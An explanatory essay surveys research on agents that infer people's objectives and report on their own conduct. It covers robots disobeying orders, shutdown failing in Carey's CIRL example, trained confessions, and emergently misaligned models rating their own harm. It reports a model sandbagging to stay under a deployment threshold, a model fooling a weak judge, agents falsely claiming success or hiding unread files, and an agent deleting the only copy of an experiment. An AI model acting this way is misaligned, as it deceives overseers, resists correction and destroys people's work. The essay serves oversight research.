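| 10 | 1.55 | 10.05 | 20 |
| 100 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 155 | 15 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 775 | 35 | 20 |

Writing 100 would have been a clear mistake if the true penalty were 10 or 5,000, but if it were 100 or 1,000, writing either of those two numbers would have worked equally well. With β = 1, the agent therefore gives about 50% probability each to 100 and 1,000, and almost none to the other values. At a new database with a 10% risk, its expected loss from running the change is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55, so it waits. An agent that took the written 100 literally would expect a loss of 10 and run the change.

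Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid world. The training maps had no lava, but lava covered 5% of each test map. Their robot planned for the worst of the rewards it still considered plausible, and it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the written reward literally. Their robot avoided lava reliably when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. The hardest version based the reward on a classifier that recognised only grass, dirt and targets, so it could mistake lava for a target.

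Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will work better. They also warn that the method needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. If the database agent's list of possible penalties had omitted 1,000, the agent would have become more than 99.9% sure that the penalty was 100 and run the change.

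### When the right objective is not on the list

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives orders and uses them to estimate what a person wants. People sometimes give bad orders, so a robot with a correct model of the person can do better, on average, by sometimes disobeying than by always obeying.

Disobedience becomes dangerous when the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the owners tell the database agent to use the slower and riskier of two scripts because the other one sends customer records to an outside company. If the agent's possible objectives differ only in how bad they make delay and data loss, the slower, riskier script is the worse choice under all of them. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot acting on its best estimate of the person's objective will never follow such an order,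 because it will treat the order as a mistake.

In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over the always-obedient robot. The team therefore recommends giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

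They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, whatever they are. For each one, it infers weights from that order alone and checks whether those weights would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the robot has the right features, they nearly always would, because some set of weights can explain almost any single order. If the weights often lead to a different action, the robot probably lacks a feature, and it keeps obeying. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and didn't worsen them when no features were missing.

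*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes errors that this kind of learning can't correct. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the robot computes 54 instead of −50. The faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. Learning which value applies wouldn't change its choice. An order to shut down fails for the same reason. The faulty robot takes the risky action when it is actually worth −50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, while the most the person could ever gain is 2.

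Carey invented these figures, so they don't measure how common such errors are, but they show that an agent's uncertainty protects people only from errors in the things it is uncertain about. A designer could make the agent uncertain about the sign as well, but Carey argues that no practical system could be uncertain about everything that might matter.

A false belief about actions can also defeat the test that Milli and colleagues propose. Carey imagines a robot that confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. A database agent might treat archiving a table and erasing it as the same action, "remove". If the owners order it to archive ten tables, it will find that it predicted all ten orders. It will then start working independently and erase the next table. Carey argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, so that stopping the agent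 does not depend on the rest of its design being right.

### Noticing that no known objective fits

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, developed a way for a robot to notice that its list of objectives is incomplete. They worked with a robot arm that learns how to carry a cup when a person moves it by hand. The robot assigns each path a cost, which is the sum of features such as distance from the table, each multiplied by a weight. It assumes that people prefer low-cost paths:

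P(path given weights and β) is proportional to exp(−β × cost of the path)

In this formula, β measures how closely the person's behaviour fits the weights. At β = 0 the person moves at random, and at a very high β the person nearly always takes the best path. Researchers usually fix β in advance, so the robot must find some set of weights to explain whatever the person does. Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β and the weights together. They fix the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving β would give the same predictions. If β is low for every set of weights, the robot concludes that it can't explain the person's behaviour, and it can stop and ask.

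In one experiment, 12 people were asked to guide a robot arm from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop.

| What the people tried to do | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Correct weights with high confidence, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from their own body, a feature the robot lacked | Low confidence in every set of weights |
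| The same, from a different starting position | Wrongly, from some demonstrations, that they wanted to avoid the laptop |
| Keep the cup close to the table | No clear answer from one demonstration, but the correct weights from all 12 |

The second result is the warning the method should give. The third is a failure, because some paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, so a wrong objective fit them well. Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as robots consider more objectives, since a wrong one is more likely to fit by accident. More varied demonstrations would help.

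They also studied brief pushes that correct the robot while it moves. The robot compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the person used much more force than necessary, they were probably trying to change something other than those features. In a test with another 12 people, estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot knew about the feature they were correcting (p = 0.0017).

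In a final study, 12 participants corrected the robot as it learned. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought its behaviour significantly closer to the goal than a fixed β did (p = 0.001). When it knew the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. Estimating β did not teach the robot the missing objective, but it reduced how much the robot wrongly learned from corrections it couldn't explain.

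### A missing objective or a mistaken person

The last row of the table shows that a poor fit doesn't always mean a missing objective. The robot's formula included distance from the tabletop, and the best path by that formula was to lower the cup immediately and keep it low. Most people lowered it gradually, which looks more natural, so the fit was poor. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of how people behave.

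The same problem can arise with the database agent. Suppose the owners approve a change with a 5% risk and veto one with a 1% risk. If the agent thinks they care only about delay and data loss, the approval implies a weight below 400 and the veto implies one above 2,000. No weight explains both, and the best fit is β = 0, as if the owners had tossed a coin. The vetoed change might have involved a database of medical records, which the owners protect more carefully, or they might have mixed up the two risks, or someone might have clicked the wrong button. The agent has to decide whether the surprising choice came from the owners' values, a false belief or a slip, just as an overseer has to do for the agent's choices.

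More data can separate some of these explanations. Random slips tend to average out, as the clumsy demonstrations near the table did, while a missing objective leaves a repeated pattern. But a person's false belief can also leave a repeated pattern, so the agent may have to ask the person what risk they had in mind.

A better model of people would also help. *LESS is More* (2020) tested one that accounts for how similar the available options are. This model identified objectives better than the usual one, even when the robot lacked some features. But the researchers generated the demonstrations with the new model, so the test favoured it.

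In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot explains in words which features it is unsure about and requests demonstrations of them. In simulation and with a real robot arm, it recovered people's objectives significantly better this way than with random questions. A related method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) assumes the robot already has a list of candidate features. The robot can use such questions to learn how much a listed feature matters, but not to discover a feature missing from the list.

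### Training models to confess

Language models can report on their own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a separate confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed and judges whether the answer did. A separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty, and admitting a violation never lowers the reward for the main answer.

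In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong. If it had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward. A model that cheated on a programming task can point to the cheating, which is easier to do and to verify than solving the task. In one experiment, they trained a model's main answers and confessions against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge in its main answers by labelling sentences with false word counts. Its confessions to these failures still became more accurate,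 eventually reaching nearly 100% accuracy.

Honest mistakes are harder to confess. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed violations came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore have nearly the opposite strengths to a review of predictions. The misinformed agent, asked immediately after running the change, would sincerely report that it had protected the data. The reckless agent could confess if it knew how much weight the owners gave the data, because it would be judging its conduct by their instructions rather than its own values.

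A model may admit what it did without saying why. After training, confessions improved on most tests but seemed to get worse on one for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). In that test, the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

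### Models that rate themselves as harmful

A model can also describe its values accurately without treating them as a fault. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in many other ways. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code.

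At each stage, the models' harmfulness score was based on the worst of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts. The models also rated their own harmfulness, without being shown examples of their behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original models scored 0.07 and rated themselves near zero.

| Training | Harmfulness | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
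| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 versions of the models, harmfulness and self-ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79, which is good evidence that self-ratings can reveal a change in a model's values. However, after the corrective trivia training, the self-ratings fell much further than the harmfulness did. The largest model's harmfulness fell to 0.18, so most of the remaining harmfulness was in the two smaller models. A developer who relied on the smaller models' self-ratings would have stopped retraining them too early.

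The harmful training may also have taught the models a harmful character that describes itself as harmful. If so, they could rate themselves accurately without examining their own behaviour. These models also had no reason to hide anything. A model might answer differently if it expected a bad rating to lead to retraining.

An agent's answers to general questions about its conduct can be much less reliable. In *AgentHabit* (2026), 14 models answered 96.4% of the time that they explicitly admit their mistakes when they correct themselves. In real tasks, they did so only 22.9% of the time.

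### Self-reports with and without feedback

Agents report their failures most accurately when something outside them checks the work. In *AutoformBench* (2026), where agents wrote mathematics in the computer-checkable language Lean, 2,959 of 2,969 reports of success or failure were correct, and the other ten were false claims of success. By contrast, when researchers altered the websites agents were using in *StressWeb* (2026), the agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

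More capable agents do not necessarily admit failure more often. *CURA* (2026) compared two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, but it falsely claimed success 64 times.

Agents sometimes misreport what work they did. Agents in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on these incomplete runs either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. An overseer can check such a report against the log of opened files. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found fewer unsupported claims when agents had to report their evidence in a structured format.

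### Finding the step where a task went wrong

To learn from a failure, an agent also has to find where the failure began. Rahman, Kim and colleagues studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, judging every step by what the agent knew at the time. Agents solved the task after their first mistake in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. Software agents often recovered without noticing their mistakes, because errors from the programs they ran redirected them. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback to help them recover.

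Some of the worst actions came in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. An agent that judged this run only by its score would find nothing to correct.

Other models were also poor at finding the first mistake. The best of six leading models found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, to find the first mistake, and it did better. Using it to choose between several attempts at the same task raised the success rate on one set of computer-use tasks from 81.8% to 90.2%.

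Newer models do somewhat better on a different benchmark, which uses failures by teams of agents and was introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the best model identified the step responsible for the failure in 52% of short transcripts, which averaged nine steps, and 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. Identifying the responsible agent was easier, with a best score of 82% on the long transcripts. Probes of small open models located the step far more often than the models' own answers did, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant information.

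What these researchers call "failure attribution" identifies where a run went wrong, but not why. The misinformed agent and the reckless agent made their mistake at the same step, when they issued the command to run the change. Finding that step is still useful in a long run, because the overseer can then restore the situation at that point, tell the agent the true risk and see whether it makes the same choice.
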